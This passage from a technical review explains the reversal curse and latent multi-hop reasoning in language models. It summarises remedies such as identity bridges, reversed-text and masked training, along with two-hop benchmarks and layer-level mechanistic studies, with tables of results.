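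This example uses three invented lighthouses: Skarrow Point, designed by Edith Vance; Marrick Head, by Tomas Hale; and Dunfell Rock, by Ines Corrie. Each name counts as one token. The model trains on prompts such as "Skarrow Point, designer", with "Vance" as the answer. The solution in the proof leads to the following table for these three facts, with every value multiplied by 24 to remove fractions. Each column shows what one item in the prompt adds to the score of each possible answer.

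| Possible answer | Skarrow | Marrick | Dunfell | Vance | Hale | Corrie | "designer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skarrow | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Marrick | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Dunfell | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Vance | 17 | −7 | −7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Hale | −7 | 17 | −7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Corrie | −7 | −7 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

For the prompt "Skarrow Point, designer", the correct answer, Vance, scores 17 + 3 = 20. Hale and Corrie score −7 + 3 = −4, and each lighthouse scores −1 − 3 = −4.

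The reverse question is which lighthouse Vance designed. Ma and colleagues represent an inverse relation as the exact negative of the original, so "lighthouse designed by" adds 3 to every lighthouse's score and subtracts 3 from every designer's. "Vance" adds 0 to every score. All three lighthouses therefore score 3 and all three designers score −3. These scores favor lighthouses over designers but don't distinguish one lighthouse from another. To favor the right lighthouse, the model would need positive entries in the block where the lighthouse rows meet the designer columns, and that whole block is zero.

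### The identity bridge

Ma and colleagues propose adding statements to the training data that link each item to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call an identity bridge. These statements change which table is simplest, even though they contain no information about who is married to whom or who designed what.

The main part of the argument can be shown in a table with one lighthouse, "Skarrow Point", and one designer, "Vance". Each entry is the support that one name gives to the other or to itself. Forward training requires the entry from "Skarrow Point" to "Vance" to be 1, and the identity statements require the entry from each name to itself to be 1. The reverse entry, from "Vance" to "Skarrow Point", is x.

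| Training data | Nuclear norm if x = 0 | Nuclear norm if x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward fact only | 1 | 2 |
| Forward fact and identity statements | 2.24 | 2 |

When the training data contains only the forward fact, filling in the reverse entry makes the table more complex. When it also contains the identity statements, three of the four entries are already 1, and filling in the last one makes the two rows identical, which makes the table simpler. The full proof also has to account for other terms, and it shows only that the reverse entry is positive and large enough for the right answer to score highest. A one-layer transformer trained on ten invented pairs behaved as the theorem predicts.

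The method was less reliable in a real language model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model from 2024, on 100 random husband-and-wife pairings of ordinary names, and did the same for parent and child. The model answered without written reasoning. It got none of the reverse questions right after training on forward facts alone, but about half right with the bridge.

The bridge did not work at all when written as "The name of Alice is Alice". It worked when written as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and combined with "The name of Bob is Bob" and six repetitions of each forward fact. Even then, the model was prone to copying the name it had just read and answering that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy was close to 100 per cent when each name was a single token, but only about 10 per cent for names of three tokens. It also varied from 12 to 55 per cent with the strength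 of weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small.

The training data never includes the reverse statement, "The wife of Bob is Alice", so the result is a counterexample to the view that a left-to-right model can answer a reverse question only if it has trained on the reversed fact. But the successful wording trains the model to answer "Alice" to a question about a wife, which is much closer to the test than training on a bare identity. The remedy also requires knowing in advance which relations people will want to reverse.

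### Training on reversed text

A more direct remedy is to give the model the missing prediction. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once as written and once in reverse. They tried several ways of reversing this sentence about Tom Cruise's birth:

- Reversing every word turns his mother's name into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary".
- Reversing the words but keeping names intact puts "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" near the beginning and "Cruise" at the end.
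- Cutting the text into random segments and reversing their order keeps the words within each segment in their normal order.

In the last two versions, the mother's name comes before her son's, so the ordinary next-token loss trains the model to predict "Cruise" when "Pfeiffer" is already in the context.

In a test with artificial five-word names, training on text with all its words in reverse order gave 2 per cent accuracy on reverse questions, whereas keeping each name in its usual order gave 100 per cent. A model that has learned to produce a name backwards evidently can't convert it to the usual order.

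Golovneva and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, on the invented celebrities. The table shows the percentage of reverse questions it answered correctly without writing out any reasoning.

| Fine-tuning text | Give the name (name first in training) | Give the description (description first in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal order only | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Plus reversed text, names intact | 89.7 | 6.0 |
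| Plus reversed random segments | 99.0 | 70.0 |

When only names are kept intact, the words in descriptions come out in the wrong order. Random segments of up to 25 tokens are often long enough to contain a whole description.

The gains from reverse training were much smaller for real facts learned from a whole pretraining corpus. Golovneva and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion weights and asked them to name a celebrity from the name of a parent. With ten attempts per question, accuracy was 3.9 per cent after normal training and 10.4 per cent after the best form of reverse training, for the same amount of computation. The latter also lowered the average score on nine standard benchmarks from 49.4 to 47.6, because it used half of the computation on reversed text. Reversed biographies helped models to name a person from several details, but not from a birth date alone.

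### Filling in blanks

Another way to train the missing prediction is to hide words anywhere in a sentence and have the model fill them in from the words on both sides. If the hidden word is A, the model has to predict it using context that includes B. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared this method with next-token training on GLM, a model that can be trained either way. They fine-tuned it on the invented celebrities and asked for the name, given the description. After training to fill in blanks, the version with 2 billion weights was right 88 per cent of the time and the version with 10 billion was right 74 per cent of the time. After next-token training on the same data, both scored zero. Lv and colleagues then adapted Llama to a similar blank-filling task, which raised its accuracy by about 70 points.

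Diffusion language models use this idea throughout training. They learn to restore randomly hidden tokens, and they generate text by starting with all blanks and filling them in over several rounds. Jeon and colleagues compared two such models, LLaDA and Dream, with three ordinary left-to-right models. They fine-tuned each model on facts in one order and limited answers to 32 tokens, which leaves little room for written reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on facts about parents and children and on T-REx, a set of facts about many kinds of entities.

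| Model | Parent and child, reversed | T-REx, trained order | T-REx, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | 48.3 | 92.3 | 81.5 |
| Dream 7B (diffusion) | 50.0 | 83.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 | 87.3 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5 | 89.8 | 2.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 3.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Dream's weaker result on T-REx may be a legacy of its origin, since its developers built it from a left-to-right model.

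### Why filling in blanks carries over to reverse questions

Jeon and colleagues point out that diffusion models' access to context on both sides, the usual explanation for this advantage, accounts for only part of it. Hiding A in "A is B" trains the model to restore A when B is to the right of the blank. In the reverse question, "B is …", B is to the left of the blank, an arrangement the model never trained on.

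They explain the transfer by separating what a model stores from how it retrieves it. In a one-layer model, the contribution of B to the score of A is

α × Y(A, B),

where Y(A, B) is the support that B gives to A, as before, and α is the amount of attention that the blank pays to B. In most current models, a word's position affects only α. When the model learns to restore A with B on the right, it increases Y(A, B), and the same entry is there to use when B is on the left. The reverse question works as long as the blank still pays enough attention to B.

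Jeon and colleagues prove that a training step on the hidden A raises Y(A, B). They also prove that a small step lowers the loss on the reverse question, if only the stored entries are considered. With further assumptions about the attention weights, they show that the attention scores for the two arrangements tend to rise and fall together.

They then tested the theory in one-layer models by changing only how the model represents position. On sequences of ten tokens, reverse accuracy was 11.5 per cent with a method that mixes position into the stored information. It was 43.1 per cent with rotary encoding, the most common method today, which changes attention according to the distance and direction between words. It was 99.8 per cent with ALiBi, which adds only a distance term to the attention scores. A left-to-right model scored zero. This ordering matches the theory and is good evidence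 for the mechanism in small models. The researchers found similar correlations in LLaDA and Dream, but the proofs do not extend to models with many layers.

Diffusion models still do worse in reverse, though the wording of the question accounts for some of the gap. *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained the diffusion model LLaDA on sentences of the form "A's parent is B" and then on matching questions and answers. In the trained direction, the model answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92 per cent of the time, but "Whose child is A?" only 24 per cent. In the reverse direction, it answered "Who is B's child?" correctly 47 per cent of the time and "Whose parent is B?" 25 per cent. Rewording alone can therefore lower accuracy sharply, so a drop from 92 per cent does not in itself measure the reversal curse.

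He and colleagues also noticed that the models sometimes restored only part of a name correctly. They tried hiding whole names at once and adding some reversed facts and statements about inverse relations. This raised accuracy on the two reverse questions by only 3.1 and 1.4 points.

### One fact or two entries?

If a model trained to fill in blanks can answer in both directions, it may have learned a single fact that it can retrieve from either direction, or two separate associations. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked for evidence to distinguish these possibilities in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*.

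They used four sets of facts: artificial relations between 1,000 entities, comparisons between nonsense words such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", the invented celebrities, and a hierarchy of categories with made-up names. Many facts appeared in both directions, so the models could learn that the relations were reversible, but the test facts appeared in only one. With ordinary next-token training, the models scored close to zero on the reverse of the test facts.

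In the table, "masked training" means training a model to fill in blanks using the text on both sides. "Blanked copy" is a method for left-to-right models that puts a copy of the sentence with some words hidden before the full sentence, so B is already in the context when the model predicts A. The figures are percentages of correct reverse answers for the first three sets, again without written reasoning.

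| Facts | Masked training | Blanked copy | Either method, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

Coda-Forno and colleagues trained small models from scratch on the artificial relations. On the other sets, they used BERT-Large, a Google model from 2018, for masked training and Gemma 3 4B, from 2025, for the blanked copy. The difference between those two columns may therefore come from the models as much as from the methods.

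The most informative result is in the last column, where the researchers hid the relation and B but never the source, which is the A in a training sentence of the form "A is B". The models saw context on both sides but answered none of the reverse questions correctly. This means that seeing both sides is not enough unless the model is also trained to predict the source.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined activations at the point where a model fills in the answer. If a fact and its reverse shared one representation, the activations for the two questions should be closer to each other than to those for unrelated facts, but they were not. The researchers also tested whether a fixed operation might turn one representation into the other, as subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen" in some models of word meaning. They subtracted the activations for each reversed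 fact from those for the original, and trained a linear classifier to tell these differences from the differences between separate facts. With the blanked copy, the classifier could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from a pair of unrelated facts. With masked training, it mostly confused reversals with pairs of different facts about the same source.

These results suggest that the models store two entries for each fact, one for each direction, but the evidence has limits. A linear classifier can find only linear patterns, so it could have missed a more complicated link between the two directions. The activations also come from just before two different answers, B in one direction and A in the other, which could explain why they are far apart even if the fact were stored once. Finally, the distances suggest that the blanked-copy method groups facts by source more strongly than masked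 training does, while the classifier results suggest the opposite.

The theory of diffusion models nevertheless supports the same conclusion. In the table of scores, Y(B, A) and Y(A, B) are different entries, and masked training fills both because it sometimes hides B and sometimes hides A. The link from B to A that carries over from one position to another is one the model has already been trained on. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models (2026)* draws a similar distinction for edited facts. It finds that a diffusion model may be able to represent the reverse prediction, while an edit made from one side of a statement remains inaccessible from the other. Its remedy is to make the edit from both sides.

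On this view, reversed text and masked training make the reverse of a fact explicit by training the model to produce it, rather than teaching the model to use latent information. This is useful when people know they will need the reverse, but it gives little reason to expect the model to handle other uses it wasn't trained for. Coda-Forno and colleagues propose that future training methods link the two directions, for example by having them share part of their representation.

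### Sentences that have no valid reverse

Such a tie would have to be selective. "Edith Vance is an engineer" does not mean that any engineer is Edith Vance, and a model that recalled her name whenever it read about an engineer would make many mistakes. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each invented celebrity a description meant to fit nobody else. Real parents may have several children, so the researchers asked GPT-4 to name any one of them and gave it ten attempts.

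Even when a fact can be reversed, the reverse often needs different wording. If femp are more dangerous than glon, then glon are less dangerous than femp, so swapping only the names produces a false statement. Jeon and colleagues therefore define the task in terms of a relation and its proper inverse, and warn that a test that only swaps A and B may count unjustified reversals as correct. Their theory explains how a link from B to A can persist after a change of position, but not how a model learns what a relation's inverse is or whether it has one.

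## Can a model combine two facts learned separately?

Answering a reverse question takes only one fact, but many questions need two. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a model needs to know that John Lennon performed the song and that his wife was Yoko Ono. This is a two-hop question, and Lennon, whom the question never mentions, is the bridge entity that connects the two facts.

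If no training document connects the song with Ono, the answer is latent information even though both facts are explicit. A model that reasons in writing can take the facts one at a time. Once it has written "John Lennon", it only has to answer an ordinary question about his wife. A model that must answer immediately has to identify Lennon and then his wife inside the network.

### Why natural questions mislead

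Many documents mention *Imagine* and Yoko Ono together, so a model could have learned to answer "Yoko Ono" to any question about the song and a spouse, without connecting two facts.

A model can also guess the right answer without combining the two facts. Suppose someone asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, because Johansson was born in 1984 and Los Angeles hosted that year's Games. But a model could guess this from either half of the question, because Johansson is American and the United States has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country.

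Researchers can catch some of these guesses by asking only part of the question. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) took questions such as "Who is the founder of the record label of The Centurians?" and left out either the band or the words about the record label. They dropped any question that a model could still answer, and counted only those for which the model could give each of the two facts separately. The 19 models they tested, from 2024 and 2025, did better with written reasoning than without it, when many scored zero in most categories of question.

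This filter cannot detect a memorised answer. A model that has read about The Centurians and the founder of their label in the same article may fail both partial questions and still get the full one right, so a correct answer may not show that the model combined two facts.

### A test that removes shortcuts

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, released in 2024 and published in 2025) dealt with memorised answers more directly. Its test, SOCRATES, excludes questions whose first item and answer might have appeared together in training, such as one that leads from Scarlett Johansson to the United States. The researchers also chose the relations and facts carefully, and removed questions that a model might guess or answer from part of the wording.

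The best models of 2024 could combine facts without written reasoning, but only for some kinds of question. When they knew both single facts, they correctly answered about 80 per cent of questions whose bridge entity was a country, but only about 5 per cent of those whose bridge entity was a year. An average score on two-hop questions therefore depends heavily on which kinds of bridge entity the test contains.

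The 80 per cent figure is good evidence that models can combine facts from pretraining, but it isn't conclusive because outsiders can only estimate which names appeared together in the training data. Balesni and colleagues consider filtering for such overlaps too difficult in a pretraining corpus to settle how much models memorise, so they used invented facts instead.

### Two invented facts, learned apart

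The invented facts came in 693 triplets, each of two people and a city. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

For 450 of the triplets, the training data contained the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered once directly and once with written reasoning. The models could learn from these demonstrations how to answer such questions. For the other 243, the data contained only the single facts, in separate documents, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. Every item appeared in 30 paraphrases, for a total of 68,580 training examples (450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30).

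Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models from 2024 on this data: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four could recall the single facts. They answered the new two-hop questions fairly well when they reasoned in writing, but did no better than chance when they had to answer directly.

A model might have formed a link between Russ and Showing that was too weak to affect its answers. The researchers checked for this in Llama and Qwen, the two models for which they could compute the probability of any answer. Throughout training, the loss on the correct cities was almost the same as the loss on cities picked at random from other test questions, so they found no sign of a weak link.

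The demonstrations didn't help with direct answers either. Llama's direct answers stayed at chance whether the training data included all the demonstrations, only the direct ones or none. Removing the examples of written reasoning made Llama's written reasoning much worse, so it did learn from those.

### Two attempts at a repair

Balesni and colleagues then tried to make Llama 3 8B combine the facts by intervening inside the network. Their first attempt targeted where the model stores each fact. A transformer passes text through a sequence of layers, 32 in this model. To answer directly, it has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace, because the early layers have already run by the time a late layer finds Hay.

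If training placed facts in layers at random, about half of the pairs would be in the right order and accuracy should be around 50 per cent. Storage order alone therefore could not explain scores at chance, but it might have contributed. To test this, the researchers trained roughly the first 12 layers on facts about spouses, the next 12 on facts about birthplaces, and then all the layers on two-hop questions. They ran this sequence twice. The loss on direct answers fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts and at written reasoning, so the test was imperfect.

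The second attempt added training on the bridge entity. Ordinary training scores only the final answer, so a model can succeed by memorising "Showing" without first finding Hay. Balesni and colleagues added a term to the loss that pushed the activations in one layer towards "Hay" just after the model had read the description of Russ's spouse. They tried two versions of this term, which fell to zero on the training questions but stayed near the level expected by chance on new ones. The model had apparently learned the right bridge entity for each training question without learning how to find one for a new question.

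Neither version required the later layers to use the bridge entity, so stronger supervision might still work. The researchers also mention the mix of training data as a possible cause. Each bridge entity appeared in only two single facts and at most one two-hop question, and earlier work with small models had found that the ratio of single facts to two-hop questions matters.

### When the combination succeeds

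Llama 3 8B did better than chance when both facts about a triplet appeared in the same training document, with the marriage first and the birthplace second. It also did better than chance without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts mixed with those of ten other triplets. However, *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion weights, trained from scratch on a trillion tokens, barely managed two-hop questions even with the facts in the prompt.

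Balesni and colleagues count the result with shared documents as two-hop reasoning, but they also raise a simpler explanation. A model trained on "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing" has to predict "Showing" with "Russ" already in the context. It can therefore learn a direct link from Russ to Showing and later answer where Russ's spouse was born without using Hay.

Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers separated the two facts with sentences about the couple's heights and hobbies. It fell when they inserted facts about three other triplets, and with ten it was back at chance, although the loss was still slightly better than chance. This matters for natural questions because facts that people tend to ask about together often appear in the same document.

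The more convincing success came from combining a newly learned fact with one from pretraining. The researchers created 17 small datasets that linked fictional people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these and then asked about the real things, such as who created Hassan-Virtanen's favorite language. The answer, Martin Odersky, had to come from pretraining, and no document could have mentioned him together with an invented person.

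Llama recalled over 99 per cent of the new facts and about 65 per cent of the old ones, but answered only about 20 per cent of the two-hop questions directly. If it had combined the facts whenever it could recall both, it would have scored around 65 per cent, more than three times as high. The scores varied widely between types of fact. Some of the datasets may contain hints, since in one example Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. But a surname doesn't help identify a programming language, and 20 per cent is well above what Balesni and colleagues measured for two invented facts.

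The researchers found this contrast surprising and could not fully explain it. If facts learned in fine-tuning were stored in a form that the network cannot combine, models should have failed the mixed questions too. Differences in learning rate, number of training passes and paraphrasing did not explain the contrast either. The researchers suggest that a bridge entity learned as the answer to one question may be hard to use as the start of the next. The mixed experiments always put the new fact first, so they don't show whether a model could start from an old fact and finish with a new one.

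Balesni and colleagues warn that tests using natural questions can overstate a model's ability to combine facts, because the model may have memorised the answer or seen the facts together. Artificial experiments can also understate this ability, because fine-tuning on invented facts is unlike the way a model learns most of what it knows. Someone who had seen only their first experiment might have concluded that language models cannot combine separate facts without writing out the steps, but the mixed experiment showed that they can.

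### Results from newer models

Later tests use much stronger models and facts learned in pretraining. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses 967 multiple-choice questions that each chain four steps, at least one of them mathematical. The table shows the percentage that four commercial models from 2025 and 2026 answered correctly. Guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
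|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.9 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 49.0 | 72.1 |

Gu and colleagues also asked about each step separately. When a model got every step right, its direct answers to the full question were correct only about 60 per cent of the time, averaged across models. Written reasoning raised accuracy on these questions by 21.9 percentage points. When a model got three of the steps wrong, written reasoning made no difference, presumably because the model knew too little of what it needed.

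It is hard to tell from the 60 per cent score how well a model can combine facts. If a model either works out the answer or picks one of four options at random, a score of 60 per cent means it worked out about 47 per cent of the answers. The options can also reveal part of the chain. One question asks which political party in the country of *Candida*'s author was founded a certain number of years before 1968. The options are Fine Gael, the Labour Party, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin, so a model can tell that the country is Ireland without knowing that Bernard Shaw wrote the play. On the other hand, the number of years is the number of three-member committees that can be formed from seven people, and a model that knows the facts may still get that calculation wrong.

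In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) built a test with fewer of these problems. A typical question is "Which element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Few documents are likely to mention Tesla's age at death and radon together, and always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5 per cent of the time. Lack of knowledge would not explain failures either, because Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) answered 99.7 per cent of the single questions correctly, and 96.8 per cent of the chained ones when it could reason in writing.

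GPT-4 (2023) answered 9.7 per cent of the two-hop questions directly, Claude Opus 4 (2025) answered 17 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro (2025) answered 46 per cent. When Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler, Opus 4's score rose to 31 per cent and Gemini's to 60 per cent. With this filler, Gemini also answered 34 per cent of three-hop questions, but no model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

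Gemini's scores are somewhat uncertain because users cannot switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt prompted it to start with the answer and marked any response that came with reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt put the chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated the results at a little under 10 per cent. Most of the bridge entities in this test are numbers, so the results suggest that the near-total failure on years in SOCRATES was not a lasting limit, though the two tests are too different to compare directly.

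Greenblatt also tested recalling two facts separately from using recalled facts to find another. When asked to add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.7 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89 per cent. On similar questions that required naming the element whose atomic number was the sum, Opus 4.5 fell to 7.3 per cent and Gemini to 36 per cent. The models could usually recall two facts and add them, so much of the difficulty came from using the result to look up something else.

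Open models show a similar weakness with longer chains of facts. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models, with reasoning switched off, on chains from the database Wikidata. They kept only chains for which the model knew every fact. The models correctly answered 37 to 64 per cent of two-hop questions, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", but at most 12 per cent of four-hop questions. The models did far better when the prompt included the facts.

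These scores may overstate how well the models combine facts. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly links non-neighbouring items, but a training document can still mention two such items together. Some descriptions are also so familiar that a model may treat them as names, a problem Greenblatt avoided. "The 17th US president" is practically another name for Andrew Johnson, and "the director of Jaws" may be much the same for Steven Spielberg.

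At least one newer model can follow longer chains of facts from memory, according to a small, informal test of two OpenAI models. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…*, Rohan Subramani (2026) wrote 24 new prompts and gave each one to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol at least 20 times, with no reasoning tokens recorded on any attempt. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol's at two or three. Astra's looped design, which runs text through the same layers more than once, may be part of the reason.

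One group of prompts asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The prompts identified the inventor as the person a capital city's airport is named after, and they differed only in how they identified the city. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| How the prompt identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
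| As the capital furthest down the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| As the capital furthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

Einstein's birthplace is hardly an obscure fact, but having to supply it cut Astra's accuracy by two thirds.

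## Why does the second step of a two-hop question fail inside the network?

When Balesni and colleagues controlled which layers of Llama 3 8B stored each fact, the model's direct answers to two-hop questions stayed close to chance. But other experiments suggest that the order of the layers explains many such failures.

### One pass through the layers

As a transformer processes "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it keeps a separate hidden state for every token. Each layer updates the states produced by the layer before it, and the last layer's state at "is" determines the next word. Within each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each state separately. Much of a model's factual knowledge seems to be in the weights of these feed-forward networks.

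A transformer normally runs each layer only once per token, so information can travel from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, but not in reverse. If layer 9 identifies the performer as John Lennon, weights in layer 5 that link Lennon to Yoko Ono can't be used, because that layer has already run. A model that writes "John Lennon" avoids the problem, because the name then enters at the first layer.

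In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the two steps inside six open Llama and Pythia models from 2023 and 2024 as the models answered directly. To find out what a hidden state represented, they copied it into a placeholder at the end of a second prompt, after short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. If the model then described John Lennon, they counted the state as representing him.

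For questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the method found the bridge entity at the word "Imagine", or its equivalent, in 46 per cent of cases. The bridge entity first appeared around layer 9 of 32 on average. The answer appeared at the last token in 74 per cent of cases, between layers 13 and 14 on average. When the model knew both facts but got the two-hop question wrong, the bridge entity appeared just as often but three layers later. The other models showed this delay less clearly, and in two of the six the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes. The delay can therefore explain only some of the errors.

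Biran and colleagues then tested whether using the lower layers again could correct the failures. They copied a hidden state from a higher layer into a lower one, at the same token, and let the model continue from there. For 32 to 66 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and the token, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has almost 500 such pairs, and the researchers needed the right answer to tell which ones worked, so luck may explain some of the corrections. But the result fits the idea that lower layers contain facts that higher layers lack.

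### A small network that learns to combine facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on an invented world of 2,000 entities, with 20 facts about each. The training data included all 40,000 facts individually, plus two-hop statements built from 95 per cent of them. The other 5 per cent appeared only as individual facts.

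The network had learned its training data almost perfectly after about 14,000 steps, but until then it answered at most 9.2 per cent of new two-hop questions about the 95 per cent. After about 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them. Researchers call such delayed generalisation grokking.

Wang and colleagues explain the delay by comparing how much the network has to store. The training data contained 273,600 two-hop statements, or 7.2 for each of the 38,000 facts used in them. A network that memorised everything would have to store these as well as the 40,000 single facts, whereas one that worked out the two-hop answers would need at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 items. The network can learn to memorise more quickly, but weight decay, which keeps weights small, gradually favours the solution that stores less. Consistent with this explanation, the network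 generalised sooner with stronger weight decay or more two-hop statements per fact. Enlarging the dataset without changing that ratio made no difference.

The network needs two copies of a fact because it looks up facts at two stages, finding the bridge entity in the layers up to layer 5 and the answer in the layers above. But training creates an upper copy of a fact only if the fact has served as the second step of a two-hop statement. Even after 2 million training steps, the network never learned to answer two-hop questions about the 5 per cent of facts that had appeared only on their own.

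A second task supports this account. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of network to compare two entities, for example by age. The network could look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers, then compare them in the upper layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. It succeeded even with facts that had appeared in training only on their own.

### Which of the two facts causes the failure?

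In these two-hop tests, either both facts had appeared in two-hop statements or neither had. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network and separated the two steps, using a design from *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose the training data states four facts on their own: "Mara's boss is Otto", "Otto's home town is Arlow", "Petra's boss is Otto" and "Otto's doctor is Lind". The first two also appear in two-hop training questions, but never together in one question. These four facts give an example of each test. In the test names, I ("in-distribution") marks a fact used in two-hop training, and O ("out-of-distribution") marks a fact seen only on its own.

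| Test | First fact | Second fact | Example | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-II | In two-hop training | In two-hop training | What is the home town of Mara's boss? | About 100% |
| Test-OI | Only on its own | In two-hop training | What is the home town of Petra's boss? | Over 80% |
| Test-IO | In two-hop training | Only on its own | Who is the doctor of Mara's boss? | Near zero |
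| Test-OO | Only on its own | Only on its own | Who is the doctor of Petra's boss? | Near zero |

The network first memorised its training questions, then learned to answer Test-II and finally Test-OI. It made no progress on the other two tests in 3.5 million steps. A fact seen only on its own can therefore serve as the first step but not the second.

Ye and colleagues showed that training a network on questions that use a fact as the first step is not enough for it to use that fact as the second. They removed every training question that used certain facts as the second step, but kept questions that used them as the first. The network then failed test questions that needed those facts as the second step and did as well as before on the rest. It also learned to use a fact as the second step sooner if training had used it that way more often.

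### What training on single facts teaches the upper layers

Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the network represents the bridge entity in the same way wherever it comes from. In the example about the home town of Mara's boss, they would replace the layer 5 state that represents Otto with one from "Petra's boss". If the network still answers "Arlow", the two states are interchangeable. States from facts used in two-hop training became interchangeable at about the time accuracy on Test-II rose. States from facts seen only on their own became interchangeable later, as accuracy on Test-OI rose. Replacing the state with random noise made the network fail, so the answer depended on that state.

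This is better evidence than reading the bridge entity from a hidden state. Ye and colleagues could read the entity in 92 per cent of cases while their network was still memorising and could not yet answer new two-hop questions. A state can evidently represent the right entity before the rest of the network can use it.

Since the first step worked, Zhang and colleagues looked for the fault in the upper layers. They tried to predict the network's final hidden state from its layer 5 state with a single linear transformation. This worked almost perfectly for single facts. By layer 5, the network had already found that Otto's doctor is Lind, and the upper layers only had to convert this into an output. The prediction was much less accurate for two-hop questions, because the upper layers still had to bring in and use information about Otto.

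The researchers confirmed the difference by blocking attention in three neighbouring layers at a time. For single facts, blocking the link from "doctor" back to "Otto" in the lower layers disrupted answers, but blocking it in layers 6 to 8 hardly affected them. For two-hop questions, blocking the corresponding link in layers 6 to 8 made the network fail almost completely, while blocking it in the lower layers made almost no difference.

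Training on "Otto's doctor is Lind" therefore has an effect similar to training on a fact in one direction. The network lowers its loss by retrieving Lind in the lower layers, where it reads "Otto" from the prompt, and training doesn't push it to store the fact again in higher layers. In a two-hop question, the network identifies Otto only after those lower layers have run.

The upper layers successfully look up the second fact in Test-II and Test-OI, so they can do this step and lack only particular facts. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this reading. They trained layers 6 to 8 on the missing facts, using layer 5 states as input and no new two-hop questions, and accuracy rose substantially on both Test-IO and Test-OO. They conclude, however, that the upper layers learn from single facts to map a result to an output and do not learn to reason.

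### Using the same layers twice

A looped network runs a set of layers, then feeds the results through the same layers again, so any fact stored for the first pass is also available in the second. Wang and colleagues had found that this let their network combine facts it had seen only separately. Zhang and colleagues tested looped versions of two network designs on symbols and on sentences based on Wikidata. The table gives the percentage of two-hop questions the networks answered correctly without written reasoning.

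| Looped network and data | Test-II | Test-OI | Test-IO | Test-OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, symbols | 100 | 97 | 97 | 84 |
| Llama design, symbols | 100 | 99 | 83 | 54 |
| GPT-2 design, sentences | 100 | 98 | 79 | 66 |
| Llama design, sentences | 99 | 98 | 74 | 62 |

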